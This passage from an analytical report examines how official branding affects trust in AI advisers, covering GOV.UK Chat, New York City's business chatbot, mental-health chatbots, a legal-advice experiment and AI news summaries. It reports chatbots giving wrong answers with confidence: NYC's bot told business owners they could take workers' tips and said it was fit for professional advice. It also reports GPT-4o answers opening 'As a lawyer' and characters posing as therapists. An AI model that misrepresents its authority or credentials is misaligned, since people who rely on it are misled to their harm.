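The best user research on an organisation-backed adviser comes from the British government, which has been testing GOV.UK Chat since 2023. The assistant finds relevant pages in the government's published guidance, and a language model writes an answer based on them. The Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to a pilot. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), its report on the pilot, states that some users (it doesn't give a number) dismissed the risk of errors because they associated the GOV.UK brand with credibility and a duty of care.

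Later testing, described in the service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), turned up three mistaken beliefs:

- An answer would be wrong only if the user had asked the question badly.
- An answer could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- If an answer was wrong, the user would be able to tell.

Anyone who holds one of these beliefs has little reason to check an answer. The second belief is an easy mistake because the guidance itself is usually reliable. But an answer drawn entirely from correct pages can still be wrong, because a language model can leave out a condition or combine two rules that don't belong together.

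The designers tried different logos and found that the GOV.UK crown made people think the chatbot was trustworthy. They gave it an avatar, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental" to set it apart from the main website. A short warning on the start page was not effective enough, and neither was a separate page before the chat. They then split the warning into timed messages within the chat, and users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

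After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the answers could be inaccurate. That was much higher than in earlier tests, but the researchers had also reworded the question, which may explain some of the rise. The service also saw people follow the links to the guidance when they wanted reassurance or more detail, but it did not publish how often.

The new messages presented errors as a limitation of all generative AI, so that users wouldn't think the problem was specific to GOV.UK Chat. That is accurate, but users may accept that chatbots make mistakes and still assume that the government has checked its own. Some of the project's other statements could encourage that assumption. In ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, two members of the team say that "users can trust the answer comes from government". They were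 describing where the information comes from, but a reader could easily take it as a promise that the answer is right.

The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the share of answers rated accurate had risen from 76% to 90% by March 2026. In a trial of the app version, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, or about four each. If one answer in ten is inaccurate and errors occur at random, about a third of people who ask four questions will get at least one inaccurate answer. The service's standard is strict, and many of the answers it marked inaccurate were incomplete rather than false.

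Incomplete answers can mislead people. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, describes a test from May 2026. Asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter fuel payment, the chatbot answered "No". But the rule depends on total income, so a person with another £3,000 from other sources would be over the £35,000 limit. The answer then suggested checking this, but people who read only the first line would miss that. The chatbot also said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, although it can.

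The launch version looks more like the rest of GOV.UK. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) explains that the designers applied the GOV.UK brand, removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages to save space and condensed three introductory messages into one. One of three opening screens tells users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. Users said the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from a government. The article gives no new figure for how many users understand that the chatbot can be wrong, so the figure of just under 80% comes from an older design that showed more prominently that the chatbot was an experiment.

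The terms in *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) make users responsible for checking the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, a burden that Rivers refused to place on Moffatt. A Canadian small-claims ruling does not bind British courts, and Moffatt, unlike GOV.UK Chat users, was buying something. Still, under these terms users have to doubt an official source they generally have good reason to trust. LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers, and Moffatt's screenshot was central evidence in the Canadian case.

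### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The city billed it as a "one-stop shop", according to Fortune (2024), and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, reporters found that the chatbot was telling employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, shops they could refuse cash, and landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this was wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords.

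New York City's chatbot already had a disclaimer that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the reports, the city added a more prominent notice telling visitors to double-check answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024).

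A business owner would therefore have found two contradictory statements on the same official page. The chatbot's reply may well have been more persuasive, because it answered the owner's own question. Blanchard and colleagues argue that advertising can suppress the scepticism that an organisation's disclaimer is supposed to create. Here, the city promised trusted information first and added the stronger warning months later.

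The city later made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before they could use it. It took the chatbot down in February 2026, after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). The case shows that a government can leave a faulty chatbot online for more than two years with a warning attached. The reporters documented wrong answers but not people who acted on them, so the case doesn't show how many business owners believed the chatbot.

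One of the officials responsible for the chatbot had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government." In October 2026, the city proposed stricter rules for private companies. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to disclose automated customer service, let customers talk to a person instead, and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers. Like the Air Canada ruling, the last requirement makes the company responsible for errors instead of asking the customer to catch them.

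### Professional duties that a chatbot doesn't have

General assistants such as ChatGPT don't speak for a hospital or a law firm, but some users assume these assistants have a professional's obligations. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 people about using chatbots for mental health. Seven believed HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, or similar rules covered their conversations. HIPAA applies only to certain healthcare organisations and the businesses that work for them, and most chatbot companies are neither.

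One participant equated ChatGPT with a licensed professional. Another reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have access to "the same procedures and laws, like HIPAA". That reasoning confuses knowing a law with having to obey it. An assistant that explains medical confidentiality well could strengthen the mistake, because it sounds like someone who works under those rules.

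Seven out of 21 is a third, but in a sample this small, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 17% to 55%, so the study is better evidence that the misconception exists than of how common it is. Many participants may not have had a firm belief either way, since 17 of the 21 had only a vague idea of how companies might store or use what they typed.

A licensed therapist has to meet professional standards, and a client who is harmed can complain to a licensing board. A person who thinks of ChatGPT as a kind of therapist may expect similar protection and learn only after being harmed that no licensing board handles complaints about it.

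Some chatbots make the mistake more likely, such as the Character.AI characters that have presented themselves as psychologists or therapists. Kwesi and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. Illinois and Nevada have banned AI from providing mental health treatment. These laws mainly affect companies that claim to offer therapy and professionals who use AI in their work. They do little about people who treat a general assistant as a therapist without any company suggesting it.

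In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), a language model's answers received higher ratings than those of human therapists. Such a preference isn't a sign of confusion, because someone can prefer an answer while knowing that a machine wrote it. To measure confusion, researchers could ask users of a therapist character whether it has a licence, whether it must keep their secrets and who could discipline it.

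Companies have made similar claims about legal help. Blanchard and colleagues cite a $193,000 penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on DoNotPay for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

### Acting on legal advice from an AI

Even without such marketing, people may be more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested this in three experiments with 288 UK residents. They wrote 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, based on real questions from an online forum. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a specialist lawyer answered each one.

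In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from the AI and nine from lawyers. They rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Everyone knew that some answers came from an AI, but only half the participants saw labels showing which ones. The second experiment repeated the unlabeled version with 78 new people.

| | AI's advice | Lawyers' advice |
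|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no labels | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, labels | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, no labels | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Without labels, people in both experiments were significantly more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers'. With labels, the difference was no longer significant. Ratings were slightly higher with labels than without them for the AI, and higher by a larger amount for the lawyers. The evidence that labels changed the gap is weak (p = 0.04), but there is no sign here that naming an AI as the author makes people less willing to act on its legal advice.

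Three of GPT-4o's 18 answers began with a phrase such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. Some people in the unlabelled groups may therefore have believed that a lawyer had written them. That belief can't explain the whole result in the first experiment. On average, 1.5 of the nine AI answers each person saw began this way, so the phrase would have had to raise those answers' ratings by almost three points to produce a gap of 0.49. Adding that increase to the lawyers' average of 6.74 would exceed the top of the scale. In the second experiment, an increase of about 1.6 points would have been enough, which is unlikely but possible.

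The AI's answers averaged 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge, partly because they can be sued for bad advice, while language models often sound certain. Readers who take certainty as a sign of competence would then prefer the AI's advice.

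The researchers did not assess whether the advice was correct, so a preference for the AI's advice was not necessarily over-reliance. In one example, a person asked for help after their council rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that restrictions on material and colour apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. If the lawyer is right, many people in this position could keep the fence they wanted, but someone who read only GPT-4o's answer would have no reason to suspect this.

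In the third experiment, 110 other people read the same problems and judged whether an AI or a lawyer had written each answer. They did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 (chance is 0.5).

One group judged who wrote the advice and another rated their willingness to act on it, so the results don't show that people recognised the AI's advice and preferred it anyway. Those who gave the ratings may not have thought much about who wrote what. They also only stated how confident they would feel. None of them had a real dispute, and a person who did might have called a solicitor, as several of the answers recommended.

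### Blaming a news organisation for an assistant's mistake

GOV.UK and Air Canada each put their own name on a chatbot. But when summarising news, an assistant often attaches an organisation's name to a summary the organisation did not write. A reader who sees "according to the BBC" before a false statement may conclude that the BBC got the story wrong.

The BBC published audience research on AI news summaries in October 2025, alongside a study of assistants' accuracy that it had led with the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, and almost half of those under 35 did. The research also found that people blamed news providers as well as AI developers for errors in summaries, even when the assistant had introduced them. The BBC has an interest in this finding because it wants AI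 companies to take more care with its journalism.

People may blame the BBC for an assistant's error for two different reasons. Some may think that the BBC reported something false. Others may know that the assistant garbled the story but think that the BBC should have stopped the assistant from using its articles. Only the first group is mistaken about who was speaking, and a survey would need separate questions to count each group.

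Readers also have some reason to suspect the news organisation, since journalists make mistakes and an assistant may repeat them faithfully. Readers could check by opening the article, but in the browsing data described earlier, Google users rarely opened the sources cited in AI summaries. A news organisation could therefore lose trust over an assistant's error that hardly any readers trace back to the assistant.

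These findings rest on what people said about errors, which many readers would never notice in ordinary use. An experiment could show people a summary that contains a planted mistake and is attributed to a named outlet, reveal the mistake, and then let them choose which outlet to read next. If they avoided the named outlet more than people who had seen an accurate summary did, that would be a behavioural measure of misplaced blame.

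### Testing the effect of an official name

Almost nobody has measured whether an official name makes people check less, though this is the central question about organisation-backed advisers. Blanchard and colleagues say that data on these advisers are rare and that the effect of a branded interface is understudied. None of the 18 studies in their table compared the same answer under an official brand and a neutral one. The tests of logos for GOV.UK Chat came closest, but the Government Digital Service published only the general finding that the crown suggested trustworthiness. The agency also did not compare the chatbot with ordinary search on the site.

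A suitable experiment would give everyone the same questions, such as whether they must repay a benefit, and the same answers, some of them wrong. Researchers would randomly show each answer under either a government's name and logo or an invented name with a plain design, and independently randomize whether it appeared as a chatbot's reply or an ordinary web page. Rivers treated Air Canada's chatbot and its web page as equally authoritative, and comparing the two formats would show whether users do the same.

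Each answer would link to the real guidance, which would contain the information needed to spot the errors. The researchers could record separately whether people doubted the answer, whether they opened the guidance or looked elsewhere, and what they decided. They should also ask participants who they think wrote the answer and whether they think anyone checked it before it appeared. That would distinguish people who think a civil servant approved the text from those who know a machine wrote it but trust the government to have chosen a good one.

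It would be worrying if people followed wrong answers more often under the official name and opened the guidance less. Following official answers more often would not be a problem in itself, because official advisers may well be more accurate than others. GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used assistants on questions about government, according to the service's own tests.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. In the 2025 experiment on sources by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link in 26% of the answers that had links. If an official name reduced that to 18%, researchers asking each person one question would need about 420 people under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Afterwards, they would have to tell participants that the government had not written the answers and correct the false answers.
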